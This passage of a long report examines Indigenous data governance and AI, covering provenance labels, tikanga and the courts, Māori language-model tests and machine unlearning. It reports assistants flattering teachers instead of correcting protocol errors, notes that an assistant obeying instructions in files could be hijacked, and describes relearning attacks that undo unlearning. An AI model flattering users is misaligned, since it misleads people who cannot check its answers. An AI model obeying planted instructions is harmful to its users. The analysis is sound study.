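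A company that knows where a chant came from knows whom to ask about using it, but not whether it may use it. Stephanie Russo Carroll, the Ahtna public health scholar who chaired the working group for the standard, calls provenance a first step towards letting Indigenous peoples govern their data.

The University of Arizona's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process...* (2025) reports that the standard's term "data actors" includes devices, applications and systems as well as people and organisations. But the standard makes the humans in charge responsible for how those systems handle data. In Carroll's words, "ultimately people are responsible". A program that copied the chant into a training set would therefore be a data actor, but the people running it would be at fault if it dropped the record of origin.

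The standard is still only a recommendation. West finds the same weakness in Aotearoa, where organisations adopt Māori data frameworks voluntarily and often treat their commitments as optional.

### Telling an assistant what to do with a label

A developer could go further and instruct the running assistant. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, and either document could include a rule such as "If a file carries a community's label restricting who may see it, tell the user and do not reproduce the contents."

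The rule is hard for a general assistant to apply because, unlike Mukurtu, which has a profile for each member, it usually has no profile identifying the user. It might refuse to transcribe the women's chant for the singer's granddaughter, who has every right to hear it. The assistant could ask about her family but couldn't check her answer.

Labels can also be false. A mining company could mark a report on its own pollution as sacred, and criminals could easily hijack an assistant that obeyed every instruction it found in a file. It would be better for the assistant to treat the label as evidence and check it against a register that communities control. If it found no entry, it could tell the user about the label and suggest whom to contact.

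A researcher could test whether a model followed such a rule by giving it the same recording with no label, with a label that a community had registered, and with a forged label. The recording should be a chant that the community composed for the test, because using a restricted one would break the protocol. The researcher could also ask for restricted knowledge without supplying a file, to see what the model repeats from its training. Knowledge-holders would need to mark these answers, since an outsider could not tell a real disclosure from an invention. A fair test would also count refusals to discuss songs that the community shares freely, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything.

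### An AI that enforces manners

In "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", a short story in the Working Group's 2020 paper, Michael Running Wolf imagines an AI that enforces protocol on people. A retired American marketing executive, once stationed in Hawaiʻi with the army, returns on holiday to an independent Queendom of Hawaiʻi. He has to wear a headset and pay a translation fee for every five seconds of English he speaks in public, and the bars where he can speak it freely have a ten-hour wait.

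Kuanoʻo, the AI in the headset, checks his driving record and credit history. She doubles his fee because he has a low friendliness score and his name came up in an investigation into illegal oil. When he calls her a con woman, the other passengers glare at him and his score drops to 3.32. The authorities will deport him if it falls below 3.3. Kuanoʻo apologises to his neighbours on his behalf and says that an apology or some thanks would be welcome. He whistles a greeting in the invented language they speak, and she decides it is "good enough, I guess".

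Kuanoʻo judges whether a clumsy attempt at respect is enough, the kind of judgment that Mukurtu leaves to an elder. But the visitor has nearly all the duties. No rule in the story limits what Kuanoʻo may hold against him, and his oil and credit records have little to do with how he treats Hawaiians. He can complain to a visitors' agency, but it charges by the minute and all its operators speak Hawaiian.

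Running Wolf is partly joking. Indigenous people often have to use software designed for English speakers, and his story reverses that situation. In the commentary after the story, he does want communities to build something like Kuanoʻo, starting with collections of recordings and images, though this doesn't mean he supports the fines. In 2020, he considered conversational AI the only missing part. Chatbots can now hold long conversations, so a community or government that wanted a real Kuanoʻo would soon have to decide who could overrule it.

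### The state's duties

The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (August 2026) gives the state the main responsibility for such safeguards. It treats AI as infrastructure that needs long-term planning and public accountability, rather than as a set of separate products. When infrastructure fails, people hold those who maintain it responsible. The Commission divides responsibility among the government, Māori as treaty partners, companies, and communities and civil society, and assigns none to AI systems themselves.

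Dayle Takitimu, the Commission's Indigenous rights governance partner, makes the strongest legal claim in her foreword. She cites a High Court case, *Te Pou Matakana Limited v Attorney-General*, as confirming that officials must follow Te Tiriti when they use a statutory power that affects Māori interests, even if the statute doesn't mention Te Tiriti. She concludes that the Crown is legally obliged to engage with Māori in decisions about developing and governing AI. In her view, this duty exists without a new AI law, though a court might interpret the case more narrowly.

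Sophie Bradwell-Pollak, a senior adviser at the New Zealand Human Rights Commission, told RNZ, in an article carried by the Otago Daily Times, that New Zealand cannot necessarily control how overseas developers build their technology but can decide how people use it there. Suppose the health ministry wanted to buy an advice chatbot from an American company. Under the Commission's proposals, the ministry would first assess the chatbot's effects on human rights and Te Tiriti. It would also list the chatbot on a national register, keep a way to get advice without a computer, and accept complaints from groups as well as individuals. If the chatbot repeated a family's genealogy to strangers, the hapū could complain as a group, although the Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

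The proposals are weaker for a chatbot that people download themselves. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission says that companies must look for and reduce risks to human rights, and it wants a national risk assessment system to cover them. But it asks the government only to consider the liability of multinational technology companies. It also proposes an AI safety institute to evaluate AI systems. The institute could test whether these systems respect communities' labels, if communities agreed to take part.

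The Commission can recommend these measures but cannot impose them. A spokesperson for Paul Goldsmith, the minister responsible for digitising government, told RNZ that the minister would consider the recommendations and the government would table its response in parliament. Bradwell-Pollak argued that officials' obligations apply in the meantime, "whether you're writing on paper or whether you're using a computer".

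## Can an AI system apply tikanga or another Indigenous legal order?

Officials who accept that tikanga applies to their work still have to find out what it requires in a particular case. A chatbot will answer that question in seconds, often in good Māori. Before relying on the answer, officials would need to know how Māori experts reason about tikanga, and how New Zealand's judges, most of whom are not experts in it, learn its content.

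### Mead's five tests

Sir Hirini Moko Mead, a Ngāti Awa scholar, closes his book *Tikanga Māori* with five tests for questions that tradition has not met before, such as surrogacy and genetic engineering. Munn (2023), in *The five tests*, explains them and applies them to AI:

- Tapu: does the proposal breach a restriction on a person, place or thing? A facial-recognition database that stores pictures of the living and the dead together would probably fail.
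- Mauri: does it endanger the life force of those it affects? Mead discusses transplanting a pig's heart, which may save the patient but kills the pig.
- Take-utu-ea: if there has been a breach (*take*), what response (*utu*) would bring the matter to a settled state (*ea*)? In Mead's example, a drug company that failed to warn patients about side effects accepts responsibility and compensates them.
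- Precedent: does an event in Māori tradition, including its old stories, help to frame a response?
- Principles: what do whanaungatanga (relationships), manaakitanga (care for others), mana, noa and *tika* (what is right) suggest?

The take-utu-ea test applies only if the tapu or mauri test has revealed a possible breach. Mead uses the principles only when the other tests don't help. He also stresses that the tests produce one position on a question, which other communities need not share.

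Munn suggests that developers work with Māori experts to record what is tapu, and what makes it so, in a form that software can use. Some of this is feasible. A place where someone has drowned is tapu until a ceremony lifts the restriction, so a program could track the place's status if somebody reported the drowning and the ceremony. The pig's heart transplant is harder to handle, because someone has to weigh a patient's life against an animal's, and Munn accepts that such cases have "no clear-cut answers".

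### How the Supreme Court learned what tikanga required

In 1993 a New Zealand court convicted Peter Ellis, who was not Māori, of sexual offences against seven children at the Christchurch childcare centre where he worked. In July 2019 the Supreme Court gave him leave to appeal. He died five weeks later. The judges had to decide whether his appeal could continue, and one of them asked whether tikanga, which neither side had raised, was relevant.

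The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Ellis v R* (2022) describes how the lawyers in the case learned about the relevant tikanga. Both sides agreed to convene a *wānanga*, a meeting for deliberation, with tikanga experts who had no connection to Ellis or the complainants. On the first day, the experts talked among themselves, with Māori lawyers in support. On the second, they explained the tikanga to the lawyers. Mead and Temara wrote up the conclusions in *Statement of Tikanga* (2020), and all the experts who attended supported them.

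Mead and Temara begin their reasoning with *hara*, a wrong that upsets the balance between people, and explain it with a story from Ruatāhuna, in Tūhoe country. A family's dog attacked an elderly visitor and drew blood. The owners tended her wounds and gave her a valuable piece of greenstone from their treasure box. She was entitled to a *muru*, a ritual seizure of the family's goods, but she accepted the stone, and the matter was *ea*, or settled.

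Nobody had reached that point in Ellis's case. The experts deliberately did not say whether the hara was his offending or the conviction of an innocent man. A person's mana survives death, and an unresolved hara passes to the next generation. Since the Court had already opened the matter by granting leave, the experts concluded that the appeal should continue, but left the Court to decide how.

The two sides accepted the same concepts and drew opposite conclusions from them. The Crown argued that the Court could restore ea by withdrawing the leave it had granted. The Māori Law Society took the "cautious" view that ea required the appeal to continue. The judges allowed the appeal to continue by three votes to two, and later overturned the convictions. A law student or a language model that had learned the definitions of mana and ea could have drafted either argument, so using the words correctly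 is weak evidence of being able to decide the case.

All five judges agreed that tikanga has a place in New Zealand's common law wherever it is relevant. The majority also abandoned colonial tests that required a custom to be certain and consistent before a court would recognise it. Justice Glazebrook regarded tikanga's local variation and adaptability as strengths. A developer who trained a chatbot to give the same answer for every iwi would reimpose the consistency those tests required.

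Judges can apply tikanga to a dispute, but they cannot change it. Justice Williams wrote that they have "neither the mandate nor the expertise" to develop tikanga or declare its content authoritatively. According to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Tikanga and Aotearoa New Zealand law, āke āke āke?*, a court in a later case confirmed that it could apply tikanga only to specific facts. Courts also decline to rule that one iwi's tikanga prevails over another's. A chatbot has no such limits unless its developer builds them in, and people often ask it questions without giving any facts.

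Even this limited role worried some Māori. RNZ's *Peter Ellis Supreme Court decision reaffirms tikanga relevance to legal framework* noted that about 90% of the judges who would weigh such questions are Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent), and that iwi, hapū and marae determine tikanga for themselves. Later cases suggest the worry was reasonable. RNZ's *Can the courts measure mana?* analysed two of them and found the courts still struggling with the concept of mana.

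A two-day wānanga is too expensive for most disputes. Justice Glazebrook described cheaper methods, including a written statement from one expert or, in a simple and uncontroversial case, the lawyers' submissions alone. A court can also appoint independent pūkenga, and the High Court can refer a question to the Māori Appellate Court, whose answer binds the High Court. Justice Williams added that in some contexts a judge may need only a learned text or a report of the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown. An AI system could help in those contexts if it found the right passage and quoted it accurately.

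### When the right answer breaks the rule

The New Zealand Law Commission's *He Poutama* (2023) includes a guide to tikanga for people who work in law and policy. The guide sets out a sequence of questions and applies them to six invented cases, including a claim to a body, a surrogacy and the regulation of a shellfish bed. Working through every question helps newcomers who might otherwise focus on one powerful idea, such as mana, and miss the rest. A program could reliably work through the questions, but the Commission warns that the guide by itself "will not equip users to competently undertake tikanga analysis" and that they will often need to consult pūkenga.

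Two accounts in the same paper suggest why. Sir Pou Temara, who wrote the statement with Mead in Ellis's case, told the Commission about a group of elders travelling through the land of a hapū to which they were only distantly related. One of them died, and the others left his body at a local marae and promised to come back for it. Under the *kawa* (set procedure) of that marae, the hapū had to bury any body that lay there for more than three days, and the travellers returned too late. They spoke of the shame of going home without him and asked whether they could at least cut his nails and take those. The hosts were so moved that they broke their kawa and let the travellers take the body.

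The other account came from the anthropologist Dame Joan Metge. A man had left home when young and lived for many years with a related hapū. When he died, relatives came to claim him, but all their speakers were women, and only men could speak at that marae. The hosts set the rule aside so that the family could make its claim. This generosity so impressed the visitors that they left him where he was.

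An AI system that knew the kawa of both marae and applied it strictly would have got both cases wrong. A better one might have read accounts like these and suggested an exception. But the hosts were waiving their own kawa, and a computer's suggestion could not have done that for them. The visiting family also changed its mind because of what it had seen the hosts do.

### Drawing law from Cree and Anishinaabe stories

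Canadian courts and law schools face similar questions. McNeil (2022), in *Tikanga Māori*, considers *Ellis* especially relevant to Canada because the place of Indigenous law there is still an emerging issue. The legal scholars Val Napoleon and Hadley Friedland developed a way to study Indigenous law by reading stories much as law students read cases. The reader identifies the problem, the facts that matter, what the characters decide, and their reasons, stated or unstated. The reader then compares many stories and drafts a statement of principles, which community members discuss and correct. Friedland used this method in her work on the wetiko principles.

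Inferring the reason for a decision is the hardest step to automate. In the Cree story of E-pay-as, the man whose raid provoked the killings refuses to pay, and another man gives the horses. One reader might conclude that whoever provokes a killing owes compensation, while another might conclude that the community must restore peace, no matter who provides the compensation. A language model could produce both readings and find other stories to support each. Choosing between the readings is part of making the law, and the method leaves that choice to people who live under that law.

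In *Canada's Indigenous Constitution* (2010), the Anishinaabe legal scholar John Borrows describes five sources of Indigenous law: sacred teachings, observation of the natural world, deliberation, rules proclaimed by people with authority, and custom. A model can learn a good deal about each from books. But deliberation makes law because the people a decision will bind take part in it, and a transcript of one council's discussion does not settle what the next council should decide.

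### Knowledge, standing and answerability

Suppose a school principal asks a chatbot whether the school can hold a swimming race in a bay where someone drowned last week. A sound answer requires knowledge of the relevant tikanga, including whether there is a rāhui on the bay. It also requires standing, because only some people can impose or lift a rāhui. And someone has to be answerable if the school goes ahead and the dead person's family is distressed.

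Better models could help most with knowledge. They could explain what a rāhui is, find the announcement and point out that it covers fishing as well as swimming. Mead and Temara describe two limits to this knowledge. First, people learn tikanga partly by living with it, through speeches, songs and everyday practice as well as books. Second, some of it is tapu, so only a few trained experts hold it. If a model had all of that restricted material, someone would probably have breached tikanga by supplying it, so developers shouldn't aim for complete knowledge.

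Learning more about tikanga doesn't give someone more standing to apply it. Justice Williams mentioned the judges' lack of a mandate separately from their lack of expertise, and a judge who studied tikanga for twenty years would gain only the expertise. An iwi could still authorise an AI system to pass on decisions that people have already made, such as telling callers, as a receptionist would, that a rāhui remains in force until Friday. The iwi could withdraw that authority at any time, and any request for an exception would go to a person. The authority would depend on the iwi's trust, which a more accurate model might earn, but the model could not authorise itself.

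Mead and Temara explain that a wrong affects the mana of a person's whānau and hapū as well as the person's own, and that the community shares responsibility for putting it right. At Ruatāhuna, the dog's owners gave up the greenstone. An expert who misled the school could lose mana, and so could her relatives, so they all have a reason to make sure she takes care. A chatbot has no relatives to share the responsibility, so somebody else would have to answer to the family, as with the AI Elder.

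### What tests of language models have measured

AI models have quickly become better at Māori. In Te Ao Māori News' *Speaking my indigenous language with new AI* (2023), Joel Maxwell called one of ChatGPT's replies "clunky but intelligible". Professional users still notice a gap between languages. Waatea News (2026) reported in March that Radio Waatea, a Māori station, was using AI for some of its English content. Its general manager, Matthew Tukaki, said the AI's accuracy was improving but te reo Māori was a different challenge.

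*BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language", 2026) describes one way to test a model's Māori. The researchers further trained Gemma-3, an open model from Google, in Māori and in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa. They then compared their versions with other models, including GPT-4o, on 1,000 questions. For each question, another model, GPT-5-chat, received a passage, a reference answer and two competing answers in random order. It chose the better competing answer and scored both from 0 to 5, considering grammar, accuracy, comprehension and whether the answer followed the instructions.

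This is a practical way to compare thousands of answers, and the random order stops the judge from favouring whichever answer comes first. But the criteria don't include dialect or tikanga. A model could score 5 for summarising an article about burial customs and still be unable to identify which marae has a three-day rule. A model used as judge may also overlook mistakes in Māori that it would make itself. Fluent speakers could check a sample of its decisions.

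Evidence from Igbo, a language spoken in Nigeria, suggests that fluency and cultural knowledge need separate tests. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) built a test from Indigenous sources covering six areas of Igbo culture and had native speakers verify it. Most of the models had serious gaps in cultural knowledge even when they answered in English, and the gaps did not grow significantly when the researchers switched to Igbo. The switch mainly reduced the quality of the language and its fit to the situation. A model with excellent Igbo could therefore still be badly wrong about Igbo culture.

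Uzor and colleagues also found that models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by matching patterns, without understanding the material, and they want human evaluation to be the standard. Their result cannot be assumed to apply to Māori, which has its own literature and far fewer speakers than Igbo. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model whose cultural scores rose when it answered in Igbo. Google has since replaced it several times, so newer models may do better.

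*What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (The Point, 2025) describes how Australian researchers gave ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot increasingly complex prompts that imitated teachers with different levels of skill in Indigenous protocols. Both systems tended to please the user instead of pointing out errors. This is a serious failing in a source of advice on protocol, because a teacher who doesn't know the protocol can't spot the mistake. More than half of teachers over 35 said they lacked confidence with Indigenous content, so the people most likely to ask for help may be the least able to check the answers.

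A test of whether a model can apply tikanga could use unpublished real disputes, with the permission of the people involved. Pūkenga from several hapū would each mark the answers. The model would gain marks for identifying the relevant concepts and recognising that the hapū differ, and lose marks for announcing a ruling. Researchers could also leave out a decisive fact, such as which marae the body is lying at in a burial dispute, and see whether the model asks for it.

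### May a synthetic voice speak after its speaker has died?

Mead's tests could be applied to the University of Waikato's synthetic voice, which speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Te Ao Māori News reports that the developers recorded a respected teacher of the language for about ten hours a day and tuned the pronunciation to what Te Taka Keegan calls the "Māori ear". They hope other iwi will adapt the system to their own dialects. According to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), Keegan and Eng worked on the condition that the dialect's speakers must own the voice and everything used to build it.

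This condition keeps the voice away from outside companies. But suppose the teacher dies some years after the university releases the voice, while a phone app is using it to teach children and read recipes aloud. Thousands of people may speak the dialect, and they could disagree about whether the voice should stay in use after her death.

Under the tapu test, a dead woman's voice reading a recipe in a kitchen could be a breach, because the dead are highly tapu and tikanga traditionally keeps what is tapu away from cooked food. That depends on whether her tapu extends to a synthetic voice, which, unlike a recording, produces sentences she never spoke. Her whānau and the pūkenga of her hapū would have to decide that. Until they do, the safest course is to turn the voice off, since the university can restore it later but cannot undo a breach.

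For the mauri test, Munn recommends the Mauri Model, which researchers first used to assess water quality. People rate a project's effect on each of four areas, from −2 (destroys mauri) to +2 (enhances mauri). In the case he describes, the ecosystem counted for 40% of the total, the hapū 30%, the wider community 20% and the whānau 10%.

The voice might score +2 for the hapū, whose children hear their own dialect, +1 for the community, −1 for the ecosystem because of the electricity it uses, and −2 for a grieving whānau. The total is (0.4 × −1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.1 × −2) = +0.2, slightly in favour of the voice. With the same ratings, but with the whānau counting for 40% and the ecosystem for 10%, the total would be −0.1, slightly against it. Software can do the sums, but the people affected have to supply the ratings and the weights.

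If the app had already read out a recipe on the day of her funeral, the next question under the take-utu-ea test would be how to put things right. The university could take the voice down, visit the family and offer something of real value. An assistant could help with the arrangements, but it could not tell the university that the matter was settled. That would depend on the family's acceptance, just as the greenstone at Ruatāhuna settled the dog attack only once the injured woman had accepted it.

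An AI system could help most with precedent, by searching for comparisons. Te Hiku's archive includes interviews with elders who have since died, which supports letting people hear the dead. Taiuru's story of Māui and his aunt's stolen voice is a warning. The travellers who asked for their companion's nails believed that a part of him could stand for him. The woman's relatives might feel the same about her voice, although nails come from the body and a synthetic voice does not.

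A rāhui offers a more practical comparison. After the volcano Whakaari erupted in December 2019, several iwi used a rāhui to ban all activity at sea, including swimming. Mead and Temara record that the iwi later reduced this to a ban on fishing and gathering seafood. By analogy, people might stop using the voice at first, then use it again for language lessons but not in kitchens or advertisements. A pūkenga would still have to say whether this comparison or the story of Māui is the better guide.

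The principles give reasons for and against keeping the voice. The teacher's mana survives her, so a voice that made mistakes or was used to sell insurance could damage her reputation and her family's. Whanaungatanga might favour keeping it if her grandchildren wanted to learn from it. The developers could reduce the uncertainty by asking her what she wants while she is alive. One of the New Zealand Law Commission's invented cases concerns an *ōhākī* (a dying person's spoken wish) and the care of a taonga. Her wish should carry great weight, but others share the dialect, so it might not decide every use of the voice.

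The voice could reasonably stop when she dies, and return for teaching if her whānau and the hapū's pūkenga agree. Another hapū might want it to speak at her funeral. Either decision would work only while the university controlled every copy of the voice.

### An aid to knowledge-holders or a replacement for them

One argument for AI assistance is that experts have too little time. Few judges or lawyers have the expertise that the Supreme Court described, and more public bodies now need advice on tikanga. An AI system could transcribe a hapū's recordings, find every mention of a disputed fishing ground and prepare a summary of the facts before a pūkenga arrives. Tupono Pahi of Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, told Te Ao Māori News at the Indigenous Tech Summit that language models bring risks for Māori but also a good opportunity.

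Some Māori might also prefer to ask a machine their first questions about tikanga. Mead and Temara write that colonisation has left many Māori unfamiliar with it. A woman who grew up far from her marae may feel embarrassed to ask her aunt what to do at a funeral. If a chatbot explains the usual practice and tells her that her own marae may differ, she may find it easier to call her aunt.

The main worry about fluent AI answers is that someone who gets one may never call a pūkenga, an expert in tikanga. Erena Mikaere, whose complaint was about untrue answers, told RNZ that there can be no governance of AI without Māori governance of data. But even accurate answers could displace people. If relatives stop bringing ordinary questions to a pūkenga, the younger ones lose the chance to hear how she reasons, and she loses some of the practice through which tikanga adapts.

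The experts in Ellis's case similarly feared that judges would take over adapting tikanga from those responsible for it. Judges at least publish their reasons, so pūkenga can read them and object, whereas a chatbot gives its advice in private, perhaps to thousands of people, and experts may never see its mistakes. Some of its answers will also reach websites and official reports, where a later model or a hurried lawyer could use them as evidence of what tikanga is.

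A tool that knowledge-holders run themselves would carry less of this risk than a public chatbot, because they could see what people asked, correct the answers and take the difficult questions themselves. But they might have little use for its analysis. The New Zealand Law Commission advises against asking pūkenga to work through the Commission's own guide, because the concepts it spells out are already obvious to them. Knowledge-holders may get more from a good search of the archive than from a draft opinion, which could also sway an expert before she had formed her own view.

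A hapū that adopted such a tool could count the questions people bring to its pūkenga in person. A drop would be welcome if it came from people using the tool to check the time of a ceremony. But if families had stopped asking them how to bury their dead, the hapū would have good reason to limit which questions the tool may answer.

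## Can a community withdraw its data from a trained model?

A hapū can limit which questions its own tool answers because it runs the tool. It has much less control over a model that an outside company has trained on its recordings, especially if the speakers agreed to be recorded years before anyone mentioned AI. OpenCanada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* holds that consent to collect information is not consent to train an AI system on it. Someone who told stories for a language project, or answered questions for a community health study, may have agreed only to that use. Whether people can withdraw consent afterwards depends largely on where the information has gone since.

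### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known precedent involves blood samples from the Havasupai, a tribe living at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. The tribal council authorised a study of possible genetic causes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. The Arizona Court of Appeals, in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), recounts that researchers took blood from more than 200 people and soon concluded that diabetes was increasing too quickly for genetics to explain it.

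Other research on the blood continued for a decade. Therese Markow, the geneticist on the project, had applied almost immediately for a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe. Researchers also used the samples to write about inbreeding and ancient migrations from Asia, which contradict the Havasupai belief that they originated in the canyon. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's dissertation defence, asked how the donors had given permission for his research, and got an equivocal answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation.

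The university had some documents to support its position. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* describes a signed consent form that covered "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which could include schizophrenia. The university's ethics board had approved research on both diabetes and schizophrenia, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. But the donors believed they were helping to fight diabetes, which was what the tribe had asked for. An archive could face the same dispute if a company treated an old release form for "research and education" as permission to train a chatbot.

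The parties settled in April 2010, so no court decided whether the broad wording was enough. The 2008 appeal was about whether the tribe and its members had given proper notice of their claims. Under the settlement, the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the blood samples. The return prevented new tests on those samples, but researchers had already used them for at least four doctoral dissertations. A community that gets its recordings back from an AI company is in much the same position if the company keeps the model trained on them.

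### One recording, from archive to answer

Suppose a hapū lets a company train a speech recogniser on its tapes, including an elder's account of the local eel weirs. The company releases the recogniser for anyone to download and also uses the transcripts to train a chatbot. Two years later the hapū withdraws its consent.

| Where the recording has gone | What withdrawal can mean | What may remain |
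|---|---|---|
| The company's dataset | Deleting the audio, transcripts and backups | Copies the company gave to contractors |
| The trained models | Retraining them without the tape, altering them, or deleting them | Traces of the elder's voice and of what she said |
| Copies that others have adapted | Asking each holder to replace the copy | Copies whose holders refuse or never hear of the request |
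| Transcripts and answers | Filtering new answers and taking down published ones | Anything users have saved or quoted |

Only the first of these is like taking back a tape. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one item in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each adjustment also depends on all the earlier ones, so the elder's tape can influence what the model learns from later recordings.

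Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Bogen and colleagues warn that people now use the term both for removing the data's influence on the model's parameters and for suppressing unwanted answers. A chatbot that declines to discuss the eel weirs may still have learned about them. If a company offers to make its model "forget", the hapū should ask which of the two it means.

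### Retraining and the shard calculation

The surest way to remove the tape's influence is to delete it from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. This is often too expensive for today's largest models, although a company can collect many requests and retrain once for all of them. The new model might still describe the weirs using what it learned from a neighbouring hapū's interviews, or repeat an account that a user has pasted into the conversation.

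Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a procedure that takes less computation than retraining the whole model, but a developer has to adopt it before training. The developer divides the data into separate parts, called shards, and independently trains a sub-model on each. The sub-models vote on each answer. To withdraw a recording, the developer retrains only the sub-model that learned from it.

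Suppose there are 20 equal shards. If a community's ten recordings are all in one shard, the company has to retrain one sub-model, which is 5% of the original work. If the company scattered the recordings at random, any one recording has a 95% chance of missing a particular shard. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so each shard has about a 40% chance of containing at least one of them. The average number of shards to retrain is:

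20 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 8

That is 40% of the original work. With 60 scattered recordings, the average rises to about 19 shards, so the company might as well retrain the whole model. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the saving disappears at about three requests per shard.

They save more time by adding each shard's data in slices and saving a copy of the sub-model before each new slice. With 50 slices, a company that had put the ten recordings in the last slice would repeat only the final stage of training to remove them. By their formula, that is about 4% of the work on one shard, or 0.2% of the whole. But the sub-model would have trained on those recordings only one-fiftieth as often as on the data in the first slice, and would probably have learned less from them.

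Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that people are likely to withdraw, but acknowledge that this could make a model less fair. For example, if all the recordings of a hapū's dialect are in one shard, only one sub-model is trained on the dialect, and the other 19 can outvote it whenever an elder speaks. Spreading the recordings across more shards would help more sub-models recognise her speech, but withdrawing the recordings would then require eight times as much retraining.

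### Why shards suit large language models badly

A developer cannot add shards to an existing model. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, a large model that Meta trained without them. A community that wanted to withdraw its words from such a model would have to wait until the model was replaced.

Small shards also produce weak sub-models. On simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with 20 shards. On ImageNet, which requires sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, the share of images with the right answer among the top five guesses fell by about 16 percentage points. A language model has an even harder task, and the company would have to run all 20 sub-models to produce each word.

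In another image test, the researchers narrowed the gap to less than one percentage point by starting all the sub-models from the same model trained on public data. This works for withdrawal only if the shared model was never trained on the community's data. That is hard to guarantee with material from the web, because the elder's interview may also appear in a newspaper article, a thesis and video captions. The company would have to find every copy, and each could be in a different shard.

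### Removing a voice from a speech recogniser

Most current methods alter the finished model instead of retraining it. Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, tried this on a speech recogniser they had trained on 100 English speakers. They wanted to remove the traces of five of those speakers without making the recogniser worse at transcribing ordinary speech. They found that information about who was speaking showed up most clearly in a middle layer of the model, and they adjusted the model so that each of the five voices no longer formed a recognisable cluster in that layer.

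They then used an attack designed to detect whether a person's voice was in the training data. Its score for the five speakers fell from 60.1% to 52.6%, almost the same as the 52.7% for a model retrained without them. The result is promising for an individual who wants privacy.

The error rates give less clear evidence of removal. The original recogniser got 8.9% of the five speakers' words wrong, the altered one 9.6%, and the one retrained without their recordings 11.1%. Because the altered recogniser did better than the retrained one, it may have kept some of what it learned from those speakers. The attack also became better at detecting the 95 speakers whose recordings stayed in, which another community in the same dataset might not welcome. Ok and colleagues did not test whether the removed traces return after further training.

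*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) instead describes removing a speaker from the smallest version of Whisper so that the system can no longer transcribe that person accurately. Someone who fears surveillance might want this, but a hapū that hopes to have its elders' tapes transcribed would not. A request to remove a voice therefore has to specify whether the system should still be able to transcribe it accurately.

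Neither method satisfies a whole community's claim. A recogniser that has lost all trace of five speakers can still recognise their dialect, and a chatbot trained on the transcripts can still repeat their families' stories. The same problem arises in genetics. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that research can stigmatise a group even when the samples carry no donors' names, if they still identify the group.

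### Whether the knowledge comes back

Researchers have tested how long unlearning lasts in language models, mostly with dangerous scientific knowledge or invented facts. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested models that had apparently lost hazardous knowledge of biology. After 200 steps of further training, the models regained nearly all of their earlier performance. The paper's own method held up best when the new training text was general, but failed when the text was on a related subject.

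Developers can undo unlearning by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that training a model for an unrelated, harmless task can reverse it. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes a case in which training on ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. The researchers who found this concluded that current methods mainly hide knowledge.

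*BLADE* (2026) retrained models on the same material they were supposed to have forgotten. Its method had left almost no detectable leakage beforehand but did worse under this test. That is weak evidence that the models had kept the material, because any model will learn something if it is taught again. A fairer test divides the removed material in two, retrains the model on one part and asks about the other. If a model retrained on half of a hapū's tapes could then answer questions about the other half, it had probably never lost that information. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that leading methods failed this kind of test in 2024, with recovery rates above 88%.

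Some newer methods resist relearning better. The one in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) outperformed the methods it was compared with, though it still fell short of full retraining.

The value of these methods therefore depends on who holds the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the removal after every update, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that this takes little compute. Once people have downloaded the model, any of them can reverse the removal, deliberately or not. OpenAI let anyone download Whisper, so retraining it now without Māori audio would not change the existing copies.

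Unlearning can also damage answers that nobody wanted to change. The cyber-defence survey describes models that learned to treat words from the removed material as triggers and answered harmless questions badly whenever those words appeared. If a hapū's name appears throughout the withdrawn interviews, a model might become worse at answering a student who asks where the hapū's marae is.

### Filters that need to know the secret

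A company can leave the model unchanged and add a filter that checks each answer before it reaches the user and blocks those that contain certain material. The filter is quick to install, and the company can adjust it when it makes mistakes.

Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so the system as a whole still contains information about it. To block a burial chant, the filter's developers would need the chant or a detailed description of it, and the hapū may have withdrawn the recording to keep it from such people. The developers could avoid needing either by blocking every answer that mentions the hapū and burials, but that would also stop a descendant from finding out whom to call about a funeral. Anyone who downloads the model can also run it without the filter.

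### Modules and data stores

Developers can make withdrawal easier if they plan for it. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model with a removable module for each data owner. Every owner receives the same public model, trains a module on their own computers, and hands over the module without the data. A component called a router then selects which modules to use for each piece of text. To withdraw their data, an owner has their module removed, and the rest of the model does not need retraining.

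When the researchers removed the module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. The separation modestly reduced overall performance. A smaller version with four modules averaged 47.8, against 51.5 for a comparable model trained on all the data together, using twice as much computing.

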